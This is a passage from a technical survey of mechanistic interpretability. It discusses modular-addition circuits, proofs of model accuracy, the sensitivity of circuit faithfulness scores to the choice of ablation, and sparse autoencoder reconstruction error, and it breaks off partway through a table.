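Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, fitted the clock and pizza formulas to the complete logits of a constant-attention model. The clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, even though the model could not use attention to multiply.

They traced the discrepancy to weak secondary frequencies. A neuron that mainly uses frequency k usually also responds a little to 2k, and this adds a term to the logits:

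−cos(w(a−b)) × cos(w(a+b−c))

This term is largest when the two numbers lie opposite each other, which is where the pizza algorithm fails. If the model adds it at half strength, the factor in front of cos(w(a+b−c)) becomes |cos u| − 0.5 cos 2u, where u = w(a−b)/2. This factor stays between 0.5 and 0.75, whereas the pizza factor alone ranges from 0 to 1. The corrected pizza algorithm's outputs therefore closely resemble the clock algorithm's. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, the pizza formula had an R² of 0.99 and the clock formula 0.85.

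Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles with this doubled frequency and gave the same formula for them, up to a constant. They conjectured that these circles had helped early in training and that weight decay had since made them unimportant. Their evidence was that the three main circles alone reached 99.7% accuracy, while the three extra ones alone reached only 16.7%. This is consistent with Yip and colleagues' results, because the extra circles correct the weakest logits, and a correction affects accuracy only if it changes which answer has the highest logit.

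### What the MLP layer computes

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP layer's output matches cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained, but they did not explain how ReLU neurons produce these functions. Zhong and colleagues checked the corresponding step of the pizza algorithm by running every input, which also treats the layer as a black box.

Yip and colleagues opened this box for the pizza models. Each neuron mainly handles one frequency and responds to a wave shifted by some angle φ, its phase. The weights from the neuron to the logits follow a wave too, and its phase is almost exactly 2φ. The phases of the different neurons are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

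∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. This explains how the layer gets from half the sum to the sum. It also explains the layer's small error, because a limited number of unevenly spaced rectangles can't fill the area exactly. The error was 3% to 5% in the model studied most closely. The pattern isn't universal. Of 151 models, 100 had neurons that all used the same main frequency for input and output.

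*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the layer as a majority vote. Every neuron contributes some of the right signal, plus other terms that depend on its frequency and phase. With enough neurons and evenly spread phases, these other terms largely cancel, which is a short explanation of why the noise seen in a single neuron does no harm.

*Assign and Add* (2026) studied a two-layer model that can add variables as well as plain numbers. A subnetwork made of the second layer's MLP and the part of its attention that copies information reached 99.94% accuracy on all pairs of plain numbers. This shows where the model does the addition but not how, because the subnetwork includes the whole MLP and would score the same whatever algorithm the MLP's neurons used.

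### Proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold explanations to a stricter standard by using them to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every input proves such a bound without any understanding of the model, but takes far too long for most models. A shorter proof has to skip some of that computation, and the explanation has to justify skipping it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the length of the proof as a measure of the explanation's simplicity and the tightness of the bound as a measure of its accuracy.

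The models receive four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They have one attention head and no MLP layer, and 151 of them averaged 99.92% accuracy on the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives a number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

Gross and colleagues replace the unexplained parts with the worst values they could possibly have, and call this a pessimal ablation. They count an input as correct only if the model would still get it right with those values. This can be much harsher than an ordinary ablation. When they zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on a number's position, accuracy did not fall, but a proof still has to allow for the damage this part could do.

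The explanation shortens the proof in stages. Because attention takes a weighted average, the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. If the model is right on every such sequence built from an input's numbers, it is also right on that input. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. Next, because small numbers get so little attention, the proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as equally bad. It then cannot cover inputs where the two largest numbers are close together, which are about 7% of the total in one model.

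| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Same, with the cheapest bound on the error this causes | 2 million | 31.6% |

The last two proofs avoid multiplying out the full table of attention scores. This saves little or no computation in a model this small, but it saves more as the range of numbers grows.

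The models are equally accurate in every row, so the guarantee falls only because the proof can rule out less. What it can rule out depends partly on how it combines bounds. A proof that bounds two parts of the model separately may combine worst cases that can't occur together. Without a trick that reduces this problem, the guarantee in the third row would be 35% instead of 70%.

A long proof can also be a sign of a missing explanation. Gross and colleagues couldn't find a way to check the copying step with little computation, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 numbers through a stream with only 32 entries. Yip and colleagues had a better explanation of their MLP layer, but they too could prove much less than they measured. Their bounds on the error were 48% to 70%, while the actual error was 3% to 5%.

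In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. They found structure that two earlier explanations of such networks had both missed. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. People have written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. That paper proposes building proofs from crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders.

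### Structureless noise

The drop from 67.5% to 31.6% comes from a very small error. In the maximum-finding models, the attention scores are the product of four matrices, and nearly everything in that product follows one simple pattern in which larger numbers get higher scores. In one model, this pattern has a strength (singular value) of about 7,440, and the next strongest has 15. After Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns from each of the four matrices, the remaining entries looked much like random draws from a bell curve. These leftover weights are a form of noise, which Gross and colleagues call structureless.

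Multiplied together, the four leftover matrices change the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 from each number to the next, so this error is too small to change the order of even two neighboring numbers. But a short proof can't use the figure of 1.85, because finding it requires the multiplication that the proof is supposed to avoid. It has to estimate the error from the separate matrices or from partial products:

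| How the largest error is found | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Bound each matrix separately, row by row | 97 |
| Bound each matrix by its overall size | 2,732 |

The scores span only about 440 from the number 0 to the number 63, so a possible error of 2,732 would make the explanation useless. Even a possible error of 97 is as large as the difference in score between two numbers that are 14 apart.

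The estimates grow because they multiply worst cases. The four leftover matrices can stretch a vector by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, so their product could stretch one by about 30 if their directions of greatest stretch lined up. The product actually stretches a vector by at most 7.6, because those directions don't line up. One would expect this misalignment from random matrices, but a proof can't rely on that expectation.

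The noise has some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random numbers of similar size, the largest error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual largest error is about four standard deviations higher. The error also tends to be larger for larger numbers. They suspect this pattern remained after training because a large maximum is usually further ahead of the second-largest number, so a small error there is less likely to matter. The pattern doesn't help shorten the proof.

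The noise cancels in the addition models because the phases are evenly spread. Nobody has found a comparable explanation for the attention matrices, and Gross and colleagues speculate that often no short one exists. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about typical behavior instead of worst-case guarantees.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, released *AlgZoo*, a set of even smaller models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. ARC lists modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding but thinks the field is not close to fully understanding the new models. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, the largest one ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The addition model that Nanda and colleagues studied has more than 200,000, so ARC evidently requires much more for full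 understanding than a formula that explains 95% of the variance.

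## Faithfulness scores that change with the ablation, the prompts and the circuit chosen

Researchers can check an explanation of modular addition on every input. For a circuit in a language model, they have to rely on a faithfulness score computed from a sample of prompts with one kind of ablation. Changing the ablation, changing the prompts or rerunning the circuit search can shift that score by more than the measured gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's. The gap may therefore come from the test, even if the circuit is complete.

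### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

1. **Granularity:** whether the units are heads and MLP layers, single neurons or learned features.
2. **Component:** whether to replace a unit's output everywhere, only where one other unit reads it (a connection, or edge), or along one whole path from input to output.
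3. **Value:** whether the replacement is zero, noise, an average or the value from another prompt.
4. **Token positions:** whether to ablate at all positions or only where the circuit says nothing happens.
5. **Direction:** whether to damage a normal run, or to start from a corrupted prompt and restore normal activations.
6. **Set:** whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

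They compared seven published studies, and no two made all six choices the same way. They then changed the test of the indirect object circuit one step at a time. The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave the 87% faithfulness score.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well above 100% |
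| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first ("John and Mary") | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The test on connections best matches the published description of the circuit, and it gives an overshoot instead of the 13% shortfall. A researcher who started with this test would have looked for parts outside the circuit that lower the score, instead of parts that raise it.

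The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's description, in a four-layer model without MLP layers. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit did considerably better if they replaced the connections' values with averages than with values from another prompt. It also did worse when they restricted it to the token positions its discoverers had specified. This second result probably points to something missing from the circuit, since it suggests that the model does some of the computation at other positions.

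In the sports task, Pythia-2.8B has to identify an athlete's sport as football, baseball or basketball. Under resample ablation the circuit got 0% right, below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement values always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they carried evidence for a wrong answer. The fully ablated model also scored 0% with these values, but roughly 33% with averages as replacements. The circuit's 0% score is therefore little evidence about the circuit itself. The researchers who found it were also only trying to locate where the model retrieves the sport, not everything it needs to produce the answer.

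The choice of ablation can create an apparent gap even in a circuit that is completely known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves the information in place while zero ablation deletes it. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit but searched with resample ablation, and their three search methods seemed to miss parts of the circuit. After Miller and colleagues stopped counting the connection as part of the correct circuit and adapted two of the methods to rate connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

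### Context distortion and misranking

Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this context distortion. A circuit can get a good score because its parts happen to work with the replacement values, even if the model doesn't normally use those parts.

To measure the consequences, they compared pairs of circuits with the same number of connections or heads, since a larger circuit would have an advantage. Each circuit got two scores:

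F = closeness of the circuit's output probabilities to the model's, on 100 validation prompts

Q = share of answers that match the model's, on 100 other prompts

F is the faithfulness score and can use any ablation. Q always uses resample ablation, with replacements from three other prompts. In one task, Q is the number of correct answers rather than its usual measure. A pair of circuits is misranked if F ranks the one with the lower Q as better.

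Geng and colleagues first took published circuits for four tasks and swapped between one component and 75% of them for random others. No search method was involved, so any misranking had to come from the scores. They found these rates among the edited circuits:

| Task | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
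| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. Under zero ablation, the circuit with the higher F had the higher Q less than half the time. When it had the lower Q, the difference averaged 25.5 percentage points.

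They then ran four automatic search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method found. ACDC removes connections one by one, EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate how important connections are, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

| Method | Misranked, resample ablation | Average loss in Q | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
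| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

These rates are hard to interpret because Q also comes from an ablated model and so is subject to context distortion. If F uses zero ablation and Q uses resample ablation, a misranked pair shows that the two ablations give different rankings, but not which ranking is right. If both use resample ablation, only the prompts and the measure differ. F compares whole probability distributions, while Q depends only on the top answer.

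Most of the losses under resample ablation are also small. In a task with one answer per prompt, Q is calculated from 300 runs, so a loss of 0.9 to 2.0 points means about three to six answers changed. With 100 prompts, a match rate of 98% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, although comparing two circuits on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty. Many of these pairs are probably so close that their order would change with another 100 prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers under resampling without being the model's mechanism.

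Better evidence comes from ten small models, each with a known built-in circuit. In one of them, the built-in circuit matched the model's answers 99.9% of the time. When this circuit was compared with edited versions under zero ablation, F was higher for the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, the circuit with the higher F matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. Under resample ablation, F was higher for the worse circuit in only 1.1% of comparisons, and the differences in match rate were tiny. For this model, the misranking is clearly due to zero ablation.

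To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference in Q of at least 0.5 points. They restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, left the circuits unchanged, and recomputed F. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of signals and counted a success only if the same selection also corrected the ranking on the other 100 prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs of a single component.

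This shows that the replacement values can decide which circuit looks better, even when they come from real prompts. It is less clear how often they mislead. With 50 attempts, many correctly ranked pairs might also flip, and we would need that rate for comparison. The restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not compute itself. Geng and colleagues therefore offer the method as a diagnosis, not a better score, and leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its inputs.

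The docstring circuit shows why the comparison with circuits of equal size is useful. The published circuit matched only 34% of the model's answers under resample ablation of connections, which fits the low scores that Miller and colleagues found. But the four search methods did not do much better with the same number of connections, 24, averaging between 28% and 37%, so the low score is probably not due to an especially bad choice of connections. Either 24 connections are too few, or this ablation is too harsh for any circuit of that size.

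### From 79 heads to 189

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes what happens when researchers keep adding heads until a shortfall disappears. The model, Qwen3-4B, is given a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and has to label a new sentence. The score, called the margin, is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. It can be read like a logit difference.

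According to the researchers, some heads write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. Reader heads then find the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and copier heads turn what the reader heads collected into logits. Other heads, which the researchers call brakes, work against the most recent label.

The researchers tested sets of heads by replacing the output of every head outside the set with that head's output on another prompt. They did this only at the final position and let all earlier positions run normally, so the test covers how the model uses the stored classes but not how it stores them.

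| Heads left intact at the final position | Margin with foo and bar | Margin with zorp and quil |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| The 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| The 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| 189 random heads from the same layers | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

The 79 heads recover 49% of the margin with one pair of labels and 59% with the other, while the 189 heads recover 262% and 211%.

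The researchers had found the first 67 heads by experiments on each role. To find heads they had missed, they ablated each head in layers 0 to 27 individually and looked for any outside the set whose ablation lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats. This added eight heads in layers 20 to 27. Only one head in the earlier layers passed the threshold, and they added it along with the next three. Judging by their attention patterns, the eight later heads were four more readers, two heads that process the new sentence, and two that attend mainly to the arrows between sentences and labels. All eight fitted roles in the existing account.

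The other 110 heads came from a different experiment, which used real words such as "animal" and "food" as labels. On those prompts, the named heads preserved only about a quarter of the part of the margin that follows the examples. Another search found 73 heads in layers 16 to 27 whose ablation lowered the margin, and then 37 more in the last eight layers, most of them copiers and brakes.

There are good reasons to think this was more than padding. The researchers selected the 110 heads on prompts with real words, but the heads also raised the score on invented labels. Random sets of 189 heads did about as badly as no heads. A large set is also expected, because no single head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. The readers also aren't all copies of one another. When the researchers removed 17 of 20 readers, the margin with zorp and quil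 fell by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the other three only reduced the loss to 0.46 nats.

But the larger set is further from the model's margin. With foo and bar, the 79 heads fall 0.28 nats short of it, while the 189 heads exceed it by 0.89. The selection method probably contributed to this. At least the first 73 added heads were chosen because removing them lowers the margin, so the heads left out were more likely to be ones that reduce it. The researchers call the circuit complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the leftover heads there no longer hurts. That is fair if the aim is to find everything that supports the right answer, but the circuit doesn't account for the model's actual margin, since the 963 heads outside it still have an effect larger than the whole margin.

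The researchers can partly explain this effect. When the labels are real words, removing the unnamed late heads adds about 2 nats to the part of the margin that follows the words' meaning, so these heads seem to restrain the model's tendency to go by meaning. For invented labels, the evidence about their role is mostly the sign of their effect. Closing the gap added many members to known groups and exposed a large opposing effect, but it did not reveal a new step in the algorithm.

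Besides suppressing heads outside the circuit, an ablation can cause an overshoot by making the task easier, as it did for the indirect object circuit on prompts with two repeated names. An error in the in-context learning study had a similar effect. The first version of the test took replacement values from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with another pair of invented labels, so the heads outside the circuit still received information about the right class. With foo and bar as labels, the 79 heads appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats, but after the correction they fell short by 0.28 nats.

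### Why scores on single prompts jump

Faithfulness can also vary wildly between prompts when the circuit and the ablation stay the same. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the cause, mostly in tasks such as choosing between singular and plural verbs. They measure

unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's behavior ÷ model's behavior|

where "behavior" means how far the output moves towards the right answer when a normal prompt replaces a corrupted one. Zero is the best value. For one prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit with 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.267. As the researchers added more connections, the value rose to around 80, although the circuit was coming closer to the whole model. They had searched for circuits on this prompt alone, so the reason was not that they had averaged it with dissimilar prompts.

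Unfaithfulness scores can be extreme partly because they divide the gap between the circuit's behavior and the model's by the model's behavior, which can be close to zero. If the model's behavior on a prompt is a change in probability of 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.081, the gap is 0.08 but the unfaithfulness is 80. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the model's behavior was weak, and that the undivided gap tended to be smaller on those prompts.

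They also noticed that when the response is stronger, most of the increase comes from the important connections, while the contribution of the many minor ones changes little. For example, the connections in a circuit might contribute 0.90 on one prompt and 0.03 on another, while all the other connections contribute 0.02 on each. The circuit's faithfulness would then be 98% on the first prompt and 60% on the second, even though it leaves out the same amount on both.

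The 31-connection circuit probably scored well by coincidence. Two quite different functions can have the same value at one point, and a single prompt tests only one point. Adding connections can bring a circuit closer to the model on most prompts but move it further away on the one tested. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a pessimistic score, the worst value for any circuit of at least the given size found by the same method. By that measure, the 31-connection circuit also scores about 80.

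Small denominators also explain why the order of averaging matters so much. Suppose a model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.1 on two prompts, and a circuit has 3.6 and 0.5:

average first, then divide: (3.6 + 0.5) ÷ (4.0 + 0.1) = 100%

divide first, then average: (90% + 500%) ÷ 2 = 295%

Wu and colleagues prefer the first method because prompts with weak behavior can't dominate it, although opposite errors can still cancel.

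They conclude that variation between prompts is largely harmless. Near-zero denominators account well for the most extreme scores that Miller and colleagues found for the indirect object circuit, which reached tens of thousands of percent. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. GPT-2 small nearly always prefers the right name, usually by a wide margin, so most of the denominators should be well above zero. Some of this spread therefore probably reflects prompts on which the circuit behaves differently from the model.

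### Different circuits for one task

So far the circuit was given and only its score changed, but a search can also return a different circuit each time. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from the same source and found that the circuits from EAP-IG overlapped only partly. They blame some of this on how the method rates connections:

EAP-IG: total change in the signal × average gradient

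their method, CEAP: sum over small steps of (change in the signal × gradient at that step)

The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to the signal at each step from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half, where the gradient is 0, and then stays constant while the gradient is 2. This rise never affects the output, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and gives the signal a score of 1. CEAP gives it 0. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

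Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings, and that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible because the number of possible wordings is unlimited.

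Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to be careful with that inference. They studied a copying task and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. In this task, the model sees A B C D, later sees A B C again and should continue with D. They obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with three runs for each of four frequency bands and a mixed condition. Circuits from different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences alone would suggest that the model has a separate mechanism for rare tokens.

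The researchers then tested each circuit on the other bands. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band also helped on the others. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Circuits from different runs on the same band also differed, with no apparent difference in function. As in the OR example, the search probably keeps only some of several interchangeable connections, and small differences in the prompts can change which ones it keeps.

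Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The circuits in these models differed in function as well as in structure. The main result still covers only whole components and their connections, and the tests could not reliably detect advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points.

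The two studies do not necessarily conflict, since changing the sentence pattern may change the computation even if changing word frequency doesn't. Circuits overlap substantially within each of Wu and colleagues' groups, so search noise alone is unlikely to explain the low overlap between groups. But that low overlap isn't enough to establish separate mechanisms. Their best evidence is a transfer test on two prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent". On the second prompt, the whole model favored the right verb form over the wrong one by 0.12 in probability, and the circuit found on that prompt favored it by 0.07. The circuit found on the first prompt favored the wrong form by 0.22, so it failed to transfer, but this is only one pair of prompts.

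If a search can return several equally good circuits, a connection that one of them lacks is not necessarily a missing part, because another connection in that circuit may do the same job. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which gives a more stable circuit to measure a shortfall against.

They also found that a common shortcut can hide how poorly a circuit performs. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. In the copying task, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. For the indirect object circuit, however, a test on connections gave a higher score than a test on whole heads, so no general correction would make the two kinds of score comparable.

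### What error bars and random circuits have to show

An error bar for a shortfall should describe the gap between circuit and model on the same prompts. With foo and bar as labels, the 79 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* fell 0.28 nats short of the model's margin of 0.55, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.50. The interval excludes zero, so there probably is a shortfall under this ablation. But it is compatible with a faithfulness anywhere between about 9% and 84%, so the estimate of 49% is too imprecise to rely on heavily. With real words as labels, the 189 heads lost 0.16 of 2.87 nats, and the interval ran from a loss of 0.71 to a gain of 0.38, so no shortfall has been established.

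These intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, not for the choice of ablation or the possibility that another search might have found a different circuit. A shortfall is better evidence for a missing part if it also appears in circuits from repeated searches on new prompts, and under both mean and resample ablation. The shortfall for the 79 heads meets the second condition, at 0.22 nats under mean ablation and 0.28 under resample ablation.

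Random circuits provide a baseline for faithfulness scores. When the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with averages from general text, the margin with foo and bar fell to −0.88 if they kept the named heads, −0.79 if they kept a random set and −0.81 if they kept none. The margins were similar in all three cases because the ablation had destroyed the behavior, so the low score for the named heads isn't evidence against the circuit. With suitable replacement values, the named heads did far better than random ones.

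Counting the margin with no heads as 0% changes the share that the 79 heads recover from 49% to 59% with foo and bar, and from 59% to 51% with zorp and quil, so foo and bar now have the higher recovery instead of the lower.

A random baseline is just as important when researchers add heads to close a gap. The comparison with sets of 189 random heads shows that the selection as a whole is special, but it doesn't test the last 110 heads separately. To test those, researchers could keep the original 79 and add 110 random heads from the same layers. If this closed the gap about as well, the improvement would come from ablating less of the model. This test should use new prompts, since heads selected for a large effect on one sample will tend to look better on that sample than they are.

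Even a shortfall that passes such checks may not be traceable to a specific component. In the first 20 layers of Qwen3-4B, the heads outside the original set together contributed 0.16 nats with foo and bar and 0.38 with zorp and quil. The researchers tested all 640 heads in these layers individually, and 636 of them changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Removing the four heads with the largest effects together reduced the margin by only 0.02 and 0.06 nats on new prompts, and adding them to the circuit left the gap almost unchanged. They concluded that the contribution was the sum of hundreds of tiny effects. Their search supports this for single heads, but it can't rule out a mechanism that spans many heads and would be visible in units of analysis other than heads.

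## What sparse autoencoders leave out of a model's activations

A contribution spread over hundreds of heads might look simpler in other units, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). But SAE features also leave out part of the activations, called the reconstruction error. Experiments suggest that this error has several sources, including features that the SAE was too small to learn and mistakes that the SAE itself adds.

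### Rare features and a floor under the error

The name "dark matter" comes from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million features in its model Claude, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, so the model probably had at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE had found. Most of the missing features would be so rare in ordinary text that an SAE of practical size might never learn them. Olah borrowed the term from astronomy, where it originally meant matter that nobody can observe directly but whose influence is visible.

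Engels and colleagues instead use the term for the variance that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A feature that is active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE could have a small error and still lack a great many features. The error can also contain things that aren't features.

If missing features were the only problem, the error should approach zero as the dictionary grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this at OpenAI on GPT-4, with dictionaries of up to 16 million features. For a given training budget, the best achievable error followed

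error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the compute for training the SAE as a fraction of the compute for training GPT-4. The error is a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), measured after rescaling all activations to the same length. With a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives 0.24. With as much compute as GPT-4 itself, it would still give 0.15, and no budget would bring it below 0.09.

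This floor is an extrapolation, and its height depends on the formula. Gao and colleagues fitted a second formula, which accounts for the number of features active per token, to SAEs trained until they stopped improving. With 32 active features the floor is about 0.20, and with 512 it is about 0.16. For a dictionary of 131,072 features with 32 active, the formula predicts an error of 0.42, so almost half of that error would remain however large the dictionary became.

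An SAE can also reduce its error without explaining more. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many features could reconstruct every activation perfectly with just one active feature, by having a separate direction for each activation. It would leave no error, but its features would have no structure worth studying.

### How much the error affects predictions

The FVU measures the size of the error, not its effect on the model. To measure the effect, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. When Gao and colleagues did this with their largest SAE, GPT-4 kept 98.2% of the performance that it would lose if they zeroed the activation. But its loss was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage, so the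 comparison by compute gives a better idea of how much the reconstruction left out.

Neither figure shows whether the SAE's errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 small in 2024 by replacing activations in the residual stream with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, measured by KL divergence. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. On many tokens, the reconstruction did about as much damage as a typical random vector, but on many others it did far more.

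A random vector may be too mild a comparison to show that these errors are pathological, as Gurnee called them. GPT-2's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A random vector spreads its length about evenly over all 768 dimensions, so much of it falls in directions where real activations barely differ. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that the model reacts much less to these evenly spread vectors than to random ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Moving activations towards other real activations had a still larger effect.

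Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found a flaw in these newer comparisons. Moving an activation x some of the way towards another activation x′ gives

x + α(x′ − x) = (1 − α)x + αx′

which adds something new but also removes part of the original. The removal alone can do considerable damage, and an SAE's error does not necessarily involve it. They therefore used the difference between two unrelated activations:

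x + α(x₁ − x₂)

If activations are sums of features, this adds some features and subtracts others, but doesn't systematically weaken the original.

| Direction of the change | Contains the original activation | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal in all dimensions | No | Smallest |
| Difference between two activations | No | Larger |
| From the original towards another activation | Yes | Largest |

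The SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful when compared with the difference between two activations. In layer 6, the two had nearly the same effect. Engels and colleagues write that Gurnee's effect disappeared, which somewhat overstates the result. Lee and Heimersheim found that the two effects were generally closer, but the results varied considerably between layers, and they did not explain why. They also relied mostly on averages, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

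The errors look less strange under the better comparison, but they still change the model's predictions much more than evenly spread noise of the same size, and about as much as a mixture of real activations. Much of the error therefore seems to lie in directions that later layers use.

This is not true of every SAE. Some researchers train SAEs end to end, to preserve the model's predictions instead of the activation itself. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that hardly affect the predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim lengthened such errors, the effect stayed small up to a length of around 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two activations in this layer are about 82 apart on average. An SAE can therefore leave out a lot of variance that matters little, and the FVU alone can't show whether it has done so.

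### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the error itself. They used public SAEs for three models: Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, fitted two regressions to 150,000 of them and tested the fit on the others:

size of the error: a·x ≈ ‖error(x)‖²

the error itself: Bx ≈ error(x)

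Here a is a vector with one weight for each entry of the activation x, and B is a matrix. Both regressions also include a constant.

The first regression explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, with weaker fits in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity, activation length or the model's loss, did much worse, although token identity did better in the first few layers. The errors of small SAEs also predicted those of larger ones, so mostly the same tokens remain hard to reconstruct with a larger dictionary.

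It may seem odd that a linear formula can predict a squared length. Engels and colleagues explain it with features that the SAE lacks. Suppose there are two, with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. When the first is present its strength is always 3, and when the second is present its strength is always 2. Then a = 3d₁ + 2d₂ works perfectly:

| Missing features present | Error | Squared length | a·error |
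|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3d₁ | 9 | 9 |
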